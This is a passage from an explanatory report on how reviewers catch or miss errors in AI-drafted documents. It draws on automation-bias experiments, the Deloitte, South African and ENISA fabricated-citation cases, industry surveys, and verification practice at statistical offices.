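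The study probably also undercounted the errors that the transcriptionists left. The students who made the researchers' transcripts, which served as the answer key, consulted the transcriptionists' versions while they listened, so they could have repeated some of the same mistakes. In a check on 33 notes, each of the two people marking errors also missed about 22% of those the other had found.

### Reliance on other checkers

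The same data provide a rare example of two successive checks. The transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors, and the doctors removed 49% of those that were left. If the doctors had also caught 91% of the remaining errors, about 4 would have been left instead of 21.

This doesn't prove that the doctors relied on the transcriptionists. The transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors, so the doctors were likely to catch a lower share even if they read every word. The doctors may also have remembered fewer details to check against, since they typically signed about a day after the note came back. To test for reliance, researchers would have to give doctors the same errors in notes that the doctors believed nobody had checked. Nobody seems to have run such a test with AI drafts either.

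The idea is still plausible, because people tend to give too much weight to agreement between sources that aren't independent. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists treated their own information and an AI prediction as if they were independent. In reporting, an energy manager might remember last year's figure of 13,150 tonnes and feel reassured when the AI draft gives the same number for this year, even though the match is a warning sign if the AI took the number from last year's column.

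### Whether experience protects a reviewer

An earlier mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, compared 27 radiologists with different levels of experience. The radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which was presented as the output of a new AI product but had been chosen by the researchers. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

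| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the beginners, but they still misjudged more than half of the images. If the AI were nearly always right, a manager observing their everyday work would have trouble telling the three experience groups apart.

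The drop in scores between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions presumably raised the scores in the first column. Separating these two effects would have required scores without any suggestion.

Very experienced readers seemed unaffected by the AI's false alarms in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless spot, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers saw nothing unusual fell from 63% to 23%. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, so the lack of change among the very experienced readers could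 partly be luck.

In another experiment, six breast radiologists reviewed 200 examinations, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The senior radiologists still followed about one in six of the altered ratings, even when a heat map showed them which areas had influenced the AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

Experience therefore seems to help, especially against a false mark that an expert can inspect and dismiss. It may help less against omissions, given how badly Taib's veteran readers did on cancers the AI had missed. That comparison is tentative because the study had no group of beginners.

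Outside radiology, the benefit of expertise is less clear. Goulas and colleagues found no significant difference by years of teaching. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology seemed to defer more to harsh AI scores, but the estimates for some of these groups overlapped with those for other teachers. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment in which doctors judged a treatment effective even though patients had healed just as often without it. The doctors were apparently no better at spotting the AI's classification errors than lay people in an earlier study.

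Knowing about AI isn't enough either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received suggestions without them. The course didn't prevent this loss of accuracy, and we can't tell whether it reduced it, because every doctor had taken the course.

Relying on AI might erode expertise. Experienced doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI detection tool. In the three months afterwards, they found growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Differences in patients or season could explain some of the drop, and Sánchez treats the result as an early signal. If the effect is real, a reporting specialist who spends several years approving AI figures might become worse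 at finding errors without AI, which is the skill the review depends on.

### Reviewers who trust AI too little

Some professionals make the opposite mistake. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, which helps explain why access to the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. In a trial with 50 doctors, access to GPT-4 hardly changed their scores on difficult diagnoses (76% with it and 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but the researchers didn't test this.

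People and AI can also work well together. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, in which two people read each mammogram. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%. The number of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds didn't rise, so the gain was not offset by more missed cancers.

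Sánchez hypothesizes that the contrast comes from how easily doctors can check the AI's output. In screening, the AI marks a spot that the doctor can check at once, whereas in diagnosis it gives a fluent conclusion that takes almost as much thought to check as to reach independently. Sustainability reports involve both kinds of task. Checking an extracted figure with a link to its source page is like checking a marked spot, while checking a paragraph on why emissions fell is more like checking a diagnosis.

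### Studies of accountants and auditors

No published experiment seems to have tested how many planted errors (mistakes put in on purpose) accountants, auditors or sustainability specialists catch in AI drafts. The emissions experiment tested this with online workers who had no special knowledge of the field. The research on accounting professionals is mostly about how much they trust AI.

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors trusted AI too little. In the experiment, auditors received evidence that contradicted a complex estimate by a company's management. They proposed smaller adjustments to the estimate when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. The difference was larger when management had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs.

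That doesn't mean auditors would review AI drafts strictly. In the experiment, the AI challenged management's existing figure, so an auditor who distrusted AI could simply keep that figure. When an auditor reviews an AI draft, the AI's figure is the starting point, and the auditor could anchor on it despite distrusting AI.

Trust also depends on the auditor and on how the AI is presented. Huang and colleagues cite a later experiment in which letting auditors contribute to an AI estimate changed how much they relied on it, but the effect depended on how much control they felt they had over events in general. According to Gies College of Business (2025), a more recent study by two of the same researchers found that the way a firm describes its system's ability to adapt also affects reliance.

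The closest evidence from everyday work comes from Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, who surveyed 277 accountants and analysed records from 79 small and mid-sized firms that use AI for bookkeeping. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior accountants tended to step in when the system's confidence was low, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when it was flagged as uncertain. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying, more cautiously, that less experienced accountants may either rely on low-confidence output or make too little use of good suggestions.

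This agrees with the radiology results on experience, but it doesn't measure how many errors accountants caught. The records show what accountants accepted, and without an answer key nobody knows how much of it was wrong. An error the AI made with high confidence also wouldn't trigger the senior accountants' extra checks. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, have registered an experiment with about 300 accountants that should measure errors more directly.

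Other work in progress includes two experiments that Holmstrom and Peters propose in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* They expect auditors who hand work to AI to lose some motivation, which could lower the quality of their judgement on a later task. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes a completed experiment on identifying fraud risks. Novice auditors with generative AI identified more relevant risks than experienced auditors without it, and experienced auditors with AI did best. However, the experiment measured what AI helped people find, so it provides little evidence about whether they would notice its mistakes.

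### What carries over from medicine and teaching

The percentages from these studies don't apply to reporting. Radiologists judge ambiguous images, and Taib's readers found only 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, even when they worked alone. Reviewers can usually check whether an emissions figure was copied correctly by looking at one cell in a table. Those who open the right page should therefore do better than the radiologists on copying errors, and the online workers in the emissions experiment caught about four in five.

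The teachers' task was closer to checking a figure, since the information they needed was on the same page. Their incomplete corrections suggest that a proposed number can still have some influence on reviewers who have the source in view. Grading leaves more room for discretion than copying a figure, so this influence may be weaker when reviewers check a table of emissions than when they judge whether a climate risk is material.

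The doctors in Biro's experiment were also writing to fictitious patients, and the teachers' scores affected no real student. A finance director who signs a filing is accountable for it and so might check more carefully. But a reporting team may have hundreds of figures to review before a deadline, whereas the doctors had only 18 short messages.

Expertise may help more in reporting than in radiology when catching an error depends on knowledge, as with rule errors and some omissions. A radiologist can't know in advance how many tumours a mammogram should show, but an energy manager knows which plants the company owns and can look for each one in the draft.

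## How do AI errors get past review in practice?

In 2025 and 2026, outsiders found false references in two reports that Deloitte wrote for governments, in South Africa's draft AI policy, and in reports by the EU's cybersecurity agency. None of these documents is a sustainability report or a regulatory filing, but each came from an organisation whose reputation depended on getting it right. Deloitte's report for the Australian government is by far the best documented case, because the government released emails and letters about who checked what.

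### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automatically penalises welfare recipients, for example by suspending their payments. The contract was worth about AU$440,000 (US$290,000). The department published the 237-page final report in July 2025.

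Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. With the client's agreement, it had used a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's computer code. Near the end of the project, its staff also used AI without the client's agreement to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They gave the AI the draft citations and a full list of sources, and asked it to follow a style guide.

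The report cited books and articles that didn't exist, even though the job seemed low-risk because everything the AI needed was in the input. Deloitte's corrections suggest that an AI tool could have garbled some of the titles while formatting them. Deloitte replaced a nonexistent article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney with a real one that had a different title but was in the same issue of the same journal. It replaced a nonexistent 2021 book by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford with a chapter she had co-written in another book from the same publisher and year. But the replacement for a nonexistent article by Carolyn Adams had a different journal, year and subject, so garbling is a poor explanation for that one.

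The report went through at least two checks before publication. Deloitte had trained its staff to review AI output against source materials, and it told the Department of Finance that their review "corrected some errors" but missed others. The client then looked at the footnotes. In emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), an official listed 12 formatting problems, nine with broken links and three with page numbers, three days before the final report was due.

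Someone had evidently checked the links, but the invented books and articles had no links, so a reviewer could have repaired every broken link on the list without looking up Burton Crawford's book.

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that book because he knew her work. He told the Associated Press (2025) that he had never heard of it and that its title sounded preposterous. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

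### Two more checks that missed errors

When a journalist asked about four of the false references on 22 August, Deloitte looked at the report again and assured the department the same day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation the report attributed to a judge in a well-known welfare case. The report cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs, misspelled the judge's name, and in three places gave the case the citation number of an unrelated migration case.

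Deloitte had therefore declared the main text sound before anyone had checked it properly. Its reply mainly dealt with the four suspect sources on its list. A wider search would have taken longer than the few hours the department had allowed.

The department also checked the references itself and recorded the results in a spreadsheet. Officials marked about a third of the roughly 140 entries for the final report as needing review. They couldn't find the source for about 20 of these, counting repeated citations of the same work. Many of the others had smaller faults, such as a misspelled name, an outdated link or the wrong parliamentary committee.

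Even this check was inconsistent. The report cited a 2017 study by the Commonwealth Ombudsman five times as "Report No 3", when it was No 2. The officials flagged the mistake three times but marked the reference "Accurate" twice, even though they knew the report contained false references and were looking for nothing else. This is a small example of how easily a reviewer can pass a wrong number.

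The spreadsheet also didn't record whether a real source supported the sentence that cited it. In the query, the journalist said that Deloitte had used Carney's article to justify a recommendation, even though Carney argued against the kind of system the report seemed to favour. Deloitte replied that this reading was misguided. Someone would have to read the article to settle the disagreement.

### What Deloitte admitted

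Deloitte's explanation changed several times. Its proposed press statement on 22 August mentioned only "a few titles" that didn't fully match their sources. In the letter of 2 September, it confirmed that AI tools had produced the faulty citations and said it had already told the client the cause. The client disputed this. In a second set of correspondence, also released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), a deputy secretary wrote that Deloitte had never mentioned AI as the cause. Deloitte withdrew its claim on 12 September, according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*.

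In an October letter of apology, Deloitte's chief executive wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with the September letter, which described a review in line with the firm's training and policies. Perhaps staff did carry out a review, but less thoroughly than the policies required. Neither letter states whether anyone compared the citations with the sources.

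The corrected report added to the confusion because its new section on AI covered only the code analysis, which the client had approved, and left out the work on citations and the court case. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) quotes Rudge as calling the disclosure a confession. He concluded that AI had done the core analysis and that readers could no longer trust the recommendations.

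Rudge was right that AI had caused the false references, as Deloitte had already admitted in its letter to the Department of Finance. His conclusion about the recommendations goes further than the evidence, because the disclosure doesn't show that the AI made mistakes in analysing the code or that nobody checked its work. Deloitte and its client said the findings were unaffected, but neither is an independent source, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis without access to the code.

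Rudge's stronger argument, quoted by HRD, is that Deloitte replaced single false references with five or more new ones. If a claim had rested on a particular source, Deloitte should have been able to name it. The replacements suggest that Deloitte wrote at least some of the claims first and looked for support afterwards, which people also do without AI.

Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its contract, AU$97,587, which was about 22% of the price. The whole contract cost US$290,000, a figure some articles mistakenly give as the refund. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) notes that the Department of Finance learned of the errors from the press. The department then asked every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year about the quality of the firm's work, according to Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner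 exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The partner in charge was leaving the firm by December, and the head of the employment department believed that Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output.

### A health plan in Canada

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar failure in a 526-page plan for staffing the health system of Newfoundland and Labrador. The province paid nearly CA$1.6 million for the plan and published it in May 2025. Six months later, The Independent, a local news outlet, reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.* that the plan contained at least four citations of research papers that didn't exist or appeared not to.

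Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, told the reporter that her team had never done the cost-effectiveness analysis that the plan cited, or even had the financial data for one. Gail Tomblin Murphy said that another paper under her name didn't exist, and that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors. The plan had used the two papers to support claims that retaining staff and recruiting locally saves money, and a government might well act on those claims.

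A third false citation, about stress among respiratory therapists, had a working link to the right journal's website, but the link opened an article on a different topic. A reviewer who only checked whether links opened would have approved the citation. After the story appeared, the journal's owner confirmed that it had never published the cited article.

Deloitte Canada admitted less than its Australian counterpart. It said it had "selectively used" AI to support a small number of research citations but had not used it to write the report, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. It corrected the citations and stood by its recommendations. Tomblin Murphy suspected heavier use of AI. The false citations are compatible with both accounts, because AI can produce them whether it is used to add references to a finished text or to write the whole passage.

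The available accounts don't describe how Deloitte or the province checked the plan before publication. A professional inquiry might have revealed this, but the province's accounting regulator decided in May 2026 that it had no power to investigate. The contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, while the regulator oversees Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm. Ricochet reports that no member of the regulator had worked on the plan. Clients may therefore be wrong to expect an accounting firm's professional standards to cover a consulting report.

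The health department said the plan's lasting value was in its forecasts of staffing needs, and that the false citations did not affect those forecasts. That may be true, but the people who found the false citations had no comparable way to test the forecasts.

Because of the false citations, the province's contracts now require suppliers to disclose every intended use of AI. This was the province's second such embarrassment in a few months. CTV News notes that in September 2025 Radio-Canada reported false citations in the province's plan for its schools.

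### South Africa and the EU's cybersecurity agency

South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, 17 days after publishing it. According to Rest of World, the civil rights group Article One had written that AI had invented at least six of the 67 sources in the bibliography. The news site News24 also reported that some of the cited journals did not exist.

The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the "most plausible explanation" was that the policy contained AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified. This is closer to an inference than an admission, since he didn't identify who had used AI or for what. He promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance, so the department evidently had staff whose job was to check the document. Withdrawing the policy was a stronger response than correcting or defending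 it, as the organisations in the other cases did with their reports, but a draft policy is also easier to withdraw.

ENISA, an EU agency, publishes reports on threats to computer systems. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, became suspicious of two of its late-2025 reports because some passages seemed inconclusive. They clicked on the links to the sources, and many didn't work. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*.

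Dead links are weak evidence of AI use because websites often move their pages. The researchers found a better clue in the address of a supposed Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group. The address contained the name APT29, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, so the company probably never had a page there. A language model could easily have made up the address from the group's more common name.

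ENISA accepted responsibility for what it called "human errors" and said it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". Chiara Gallese, a researcher in AI law, argued on LinkedIn that the agency had no mandatory verification step. She may be right, but the errors alone don't prove it, since the Australian report went through more than one check and still contained invented sources.

| Document | Known false references | Who found them, and how | What the organisation said about AI |
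|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report for Australia | About 20 entries the client couldn't find, plus an invented quotation | A legal scholar, who recognised a colleague's name on an unlikely title | AI completed citations and shortened a case summary |
| Deloitte's plan for Newfoundland and Labrador | At least 4 | A reporter, who asked the named authors and searched for the papers | AI supported a small number of citations |
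| South Africa's draft AI policy | At least 6 of 67 sources | A civil rights group and journalists, who examined the bibliography | AI citations without proper checks were the likely cause |
| One of ENISA's threat reports | 26 of 492 footnotes | University researchers, who followed the links | AI made minor editorial revisions |

The proportions in the second column aren't error rates for AI drafts. Nobody knows how much of each document AI produced, and the counts mix invented sources with references that were wrong in other ways.

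Both Deloitte firms and ENISA described their use of AI as finishing work. They have an obvious interest in doing so, because a mistake in the footnotes sounds less serious than one in the analysis. But if the descriptions are accurate, a company can't treat AI formatting as harmless. If a preparer checks every source and then has AI tidy the references, nobody has checked the version that is published. The final check would have to come after the last use of AI.

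### Why the known cases are mostly about references

Outsiders found the errors in all four cases by looking up sources or recognising that one was implausible. Christian Dietrich, one of the German researchers, said "one click" would have been enough in ENISA's case. That is too optimistic for references without links, and for the Canadian link that led to the wrong article. But searching for each title would probably have exposed most of the invented references, and software can do some of that searching.

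Anyone can run the same search online after publication. But an outsider who reads that a company's Scope 1 emissions were 12,840 tonnes can't tell that the correct figure is 12,480, because the evidence is in fuel bills and spreadsheets that only the company and perhaps its assurer can see. A figure that covers only the German plants is just as hard to spot if the company hasn't published the breakdown.

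Even when someone finds a wrong figure, they seldom suspect AI, because people were swapping digits and reading the wrong column long before language models existed. A company that discovers such a mistake can correct it in next year's report without explaining how it arose. By contrast, a reference to a nonexistent book by a real professor immediately makes readers suspect AI.

An error becomes a known AI failure only if an organisation publishes it, someone discovers it, and someone connects it with AI. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how much these stages can distort the record.

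| Stage (illustrative) | Invented references | Wrong figures |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 100 | 1,000 |
| Discovered by outsiders | 50 | 10 |
| Connected with AI | 40 | 1 |

In this example, wrong figures are ten times as common as invented references, but a list of known AI failures would contain 40 invented references and only one wrong figure. A company that designed its review around such a list would check every footnote and might neglect the emissions table.

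The known cases also tend to come from documents that experts and journalists read closely. Critics are keen to examine the bibliography of a government's AI policy, but a mid-sized manufacturer's sustainability report may have few readers outside the company and its investors. The known cases exclude errors that reviewers catch before publication, so they can't show how often review works.

Misused sources are probably underrepresented as well. A US government report on children's health from May 2025 cited nonexistent studies and drew wrong conclusions from real ones, according to Rest of World. Some of its web addresses contained the string "oaicite", which people often treat as a trace of ChatGPT. Invented studies and stray text are easy to find by searching, but somebody had to read the real studies to discover that the report misrepresented them.

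### Environmental assessments and company reports

None of the well-documented cases involves a sustainability report or a company filing, and it is unclear whether anyone has publicly traced an error in such a document to AI. The lack of a prominent case is weak evidence that companies' reviews are working, because wrong figures are hard to detect from outside the company.

There are also claims of AI errors in environmental assessments. In *Beyond the hype*, a May 2026 presentation to environmental professionals, Schramm (2026) claimed that agencies were already receiving AI-generated documents with fabricated citations, incorrect references to regulations, and text that ignored the actual site. Her slides name no agency, project or document, so nobody can check the claim from them. They also give no source for her sample of bad AI writing, a paragraph that repeatedly says wetlands are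 important.

Other writers discuss the danger without giving a case. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting* warns that AI-assisted reviews may contain errors that a project's opponents could exploit in court. The marine science blog Southern Fried Science asks what would happen if an environmental impact assessment cited nonexistent studies.

Schramm's claim is still plausible. Experts who graded AI drafts of environmental impact statements in DraftNEPABench repeatedly found incorrect citations, and consultants work under deadlines. If agency staff catch a false citation during review, they can return the document without announcing it. The public would then hear only about documents that both the consultant and the agency had failed to check properly. A named document with a false citation, or an agency's count of the drafts it had returned, would be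 much better evidence.

### Surveys of errors that got through

Surveys of people inside organisations might reveal some of the errors that outsiders can't see. Four news articles from the second half of 2026 report results from such surveys.

| Article | People surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting Today, August | Executives | 26% said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached the board or external audiences |
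| InvestmentNews, September | Users of Macabacus, a productivity platform for finance teams | 62% believed that an AI error had reached a client or internal decision-maker in the past year |
| CSO Futures, October | Sustainability, compliance, safety and legal staff at multinationals | 40% of compliance teams always or often acted on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review |
| Compliance Week, November | Compliance teams | Teams that skipped checks on AI output were nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine |

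The 62% figure comes from a survey by Macabacus, whose customers include investment banks and advisory firms. Randall (2026) writes in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* that the company surveyed its 75,000 users, but doesn't give the number who replied or the exact question. The headline overstates the result, because the survey counted people rather than firms and some of the errors may have reached only a manager inside the firm.

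Many respondents were also guessing. Randall writes that 46% of those who believed an error had got through chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". That would be about 29% of all respondents, leaving 33% with a firmer reason for their belief. But the numbers fit together better if the 46% is a share of all respondents. Since another 38% were confident that no error had occurred, that would leave 16% with a firmer reason, and the 46% and 16% would add up to the 62% who believed an error had got through. Depending on the reading, about a sixth or a third of respondents may have known of an actual error.

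Checking doesn't seem to have removed the worry. In the same survey, 85% of respondents spent at least half an hour checking AI-generated models and content before they went to a client. Junior staff were more likely than senior staff to say that AI had made them more confident in their work (43% compared with 29%). Macabacus is a software company that recommends guardrails for AI, and it may benefit if its customers agree.

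The 26% figure in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) may be more informative because it concerns errors that auditors detected, not errors that people suspected. It could understate the share of companies with such errors, since internal auditors examine only samples and some companies may not audit AI output at all. It could also overstate that share if several executives from one company reported the same incident. Gaetano's summary omits the sponsor, the sample size and the wording of the question, so the result is a reason to look for such errors but a poor estimate of how common they are.

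The survey in *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (Wright, 2026) is the closest to sustainability reporting. It appears to come from Enhesa, a company that tracks changes in regulation and so has a commercial interest in the topic. The 40% figure measures how often teams relied on unreviewed guidance, not how often that guidance was wrong. Wrong guidance could do more damage than one bad figure. A team that relied on an incorrect AI summary of which emissions to include could repeat the mistake for every plant, and a reviewer who used the same summary would approve the result.

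### Skipped checks and fines

Hodge (2026) reports in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* that teams that skipped checks were nearly three times as likely to report a fine. This figure may come from the same survey that Wright describes, so the two articles shouldn't count as independent evidence. Hodge's summary also doesn't give the actual shares, so a threefold difference could mean 30% compared with 10%, or 3% compared with 1%.

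The comparison can't establish that checking AI output prevents fines. Understaffed teams, for example, may skip checks and also be fined for missing filing deadlines. In the invented example below, understaffed teams have a 20% chance of a fine and well-staffed teams a 5% chance, whether or not they check AI output.

| Type of team (illustrative) | Teams that skip checks | Fined | Teams that check | Fined |
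|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstretched | 900 | 180 | 100 | 20 |
| Well staffed | 100 | 5 | 900 | 45 |
| All teams | 1,000 | 185 | 1,000 | 65 |

In this example, teams that skip checks are 2.8 times as likely to be fined overall, even though checking has no effect. If an overstretched team started checking its AI output, its chance of a fine would still be 20%.

Heavy regulation could produce a similar pattern, because a heavily regulated company has more filings to prepare, less time to check each one, and more opportunities to break a rule. People who admit in a survey that they skip checks may also be more willing to admit to a fine. The fine may also have been unrelated to AI, or may predate the team's use of it.

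Checking may well prevent some fines, since a reviewer who corrects a false figure in a filing removes one possible reason for a penalty. To estimate how many, researchers would need to know which fines resulted from errors in AI output and compare teams with similar staffing and workloads. A better test would be for a company with many subsidiaries to introduce a new check in a random half of them and have an expert count the errors left in each group's filings. Counting errors would give an answer much sooner than counting fines, which are rare and can take years to be issued.

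## Which changes to the reviewer's task reduce missed errors?

The best-tested way to catch more errors is to have reviewers work out their own answer instead of judging one already on the screen. Statistical offices tried this decades before language models existed, because they have to assign codes to huge numbers of survey answers and death certificates. Researchers have also tested warnings about AI mistakes, with mixed results. The evidence for the other changes in the table is weaker, and some have only been recommended.

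| Change | Evidence | Does it find more errors? | Does it make reviewers reject more right answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | Studies at statistical offices | Yes | It creates more disagreements, which someone has to settle |
| A second reviewer | Mostly arithmetic | Yes, but fewer if both tend to miss the same errors | Yes |
| Warnings about AI error | Three experiments | Clearly in two, barely in one | No clear sign |
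| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Indirect, plus the design for a trial | Probably | Unknown |
| Separating judgement from correction | Recommendation only | Unknown | Unknown |
| Planted errors with feedback | Past use in training coders | Unknown | Possibly |
| Rotation and workload limits | Recommendation, with weak support for workload limits | Unknown | Unknown |
| Skilled people first, and clearer rules | Calculations and error rates from censuses | It leaves fewer errors to find | Probably not |

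### Dependent and independent verification

Suppose a source gives 12,480 tonnes and the AI draft gives 12,840. In dependent verification, the reviewer sees 12,840 and has to notice that it is wrong. In independent verification, the reviewer reads the source without seeing the draft and enters 12,480. Software then finds the mismatch. The reviewer might still read the wrong row, but can't approve a wrong number just because it looks right.

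In *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) measured how much dependent checks miss. People checking a list of the housing units in an area added only 81% of the units missing from it. Coders checking other coders' work missed at least half of the errors. According to the researchers, independent verification finds more errors, but it costs more, is harder to organise and has errors of its own.

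*Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes a test of the ordinary dependent check used in the 1965 Swedish census. Three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample of forms. The code that most of them chose served as the right answer, and if all three differed, an expert decided. The researchers then counted the wrong codes before and after the check.

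| Item (one of four samples) | Wrong codes before the check | Wrong codes after | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship to head of household | 19 of 1,147 | 9 | 53% |
| Industry | 80 of 548 | 53 | 34% |

The check worked less well on industry, which has three-digit codes and takes more judgement. Similarly, the online workers in the emissions experiment caught most copying errors but few rule errors. Lyberg cautions that the figures probably understate how well the check worked, because they sometimes count a code as wrong even though one of the three skilled coders had chosen it. The check cost more than 20% as much as the original coding. Statistics Sweden had largely switched to independent verification by 1986.

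*An Overview of the Quality Control Program* (Harris) reports even worse results from American studies. In some cases, dependent verifiers at US agencies accepted as many as 70% of wrong codes, but they almost never changed a right one. Dependent checking therefore produces few needless queries, partly because reviewers object to so little.

Seeing an earlier answer seems to influence experts too. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, had experts recode causes of death from 30 batches of US death certificates. For each batch, one expert saw the codes of two earlier coders and another saw none. The experts who saw earlier codes put the original coders' error rate at 3.05%, compared with 4.27% for those who didn't, after an adjustment for the latter group's own mistakes. Some of this gap may come from conditions with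 more than one acceptable code, where an expert who saw an earlier code had no reason to change it.

Ordinary dependent verifiers did surprisingly well in the same study, estimating the error rate at 3.67%, almost the same as the 3.75% from a system in which three people coded independently. But they knew that someone would review their work, whereas in earlier years they had known that almost nobody would. They also had to count every difference as an error, even if both codes were acceptable. Harris and French doubted that an office could get this result in daily work without losing the cost advantage of dependent checks.

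Independent verification can be done with less staff time. In 1982 the US National Center for Health Statistics, which ran these studies, replaced its three independent coders with two and used a third person only if the two disagreed. Harris estimates that two coders would agree on about 93% of codes. Together with smaller samples, the change cut the annual staff time for quality checks by 75%. But the smaller samples also gave a batch with 10% of its codes wrong about a 30% chance of passing, up from almost none.

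### AI coding in official statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has one of the longest records of combining automatic and human coding. Employers describe workplace injuries in their own words, and the bureau turns each description into codes for details such as the worker's occupation, the type of injury and the part of the body. Until 2014, people assigned all the codes. A machine-learning system, the "autocoder", now assigns a code if its confidence is above a set threshold and leaves the rest to people. According to BLS's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, the autocoder assigned about 92% of the codes for 2021 and 2022.

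Before relying on the autocoder, BLS compared it with the existing human process on 1,000 cases that a panel of experts had coded. The human process was already elaborate. After the first coder, the bureau's regional and national reviewers checked the codes, and software applied a set of rules. BLS reported these results in slides from 2019:

| Code | Human process matched the experts | Autocoder matched the experts |
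|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 74.3% |
| Nature of injury | 82.0% | 88.2% |
| Part of body | 84.6% | 87.4% |
| Event | 52.2% | 61.7% |
| Source of injury | 62.7% | 65.8% |

Nearly a third of the occupation codes still differed from the experts' after two layers of review. Some of the differences may be matters of opinion, since the descriptions are often vague and there are thousands of codes. Even so, adding layers of review didn't make the codes reliable.

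The bureau gave the autocoder more work gradually and at first used it only to review codes, according to later BLS slides. It also returned work to people when conditions changed. In the 2020 survey, people coded every case that mentioned COVID-19 because the autocoder had no earlier cases of the disease to learn from. When a new injury classification arrived with the 2023 survey, the share of codes assigned automatically fell to 81%. BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) shows that the share for the nature of the injury fell from 95% to 72%, while the share for occupation, which didn't depend on the new classification, rose from 83% to 89%. A company could similarly send more emissions figures to specialists in the first year after the Scope 2 rules change.

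Zimbabwe's occupation coding system uses three confidence levels instead of one threshold. According to UNECA's *Automating Occupation Coding in Zimbabwe*, the system adopts high-confidence codes, while people verify moderate-confidence codes and review low-confidence ones more closely. In both countries' systems, people spend their time on the difficult cases, but they may never see an error that the software makes with high confidence.

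Offices can also use AI as one of two independent coders. AmeriSpeak (2026), a US survey panel, had GPT-4o code the written answers of 100 people who had chosen "other" on a question about race. Staff had coded the same answers separately, and three senior staff reviewed the disagreements. Statistics Sweden has considered a related approach for recoding businesses under a new EU classification. Several people used to repeat the recoding as a check, but *Quality Assurance of the Re-coding to NACE Rev. 2.1* (2025) warns that the budget may no longer allow this for the whole classification. A model can process every business rather than a sample.

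How much work this adds depends on how often the coders disagree. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which expert coders agreed on only 42% to 71% of occupations. In *Evaluating a respondent-led look-up tool for occupation coding*, office coders in a study of English adults agreed on 95.1%. At those rates, an adjudicator would have to settle 290 to 580 of every 1,000 answers in the earlier studies and about 49 in the English one. Disagreement over emissions figures should be closer to the English study's rate if the request names the exact scope, year and method, because two people reading the same cell should get the same number.

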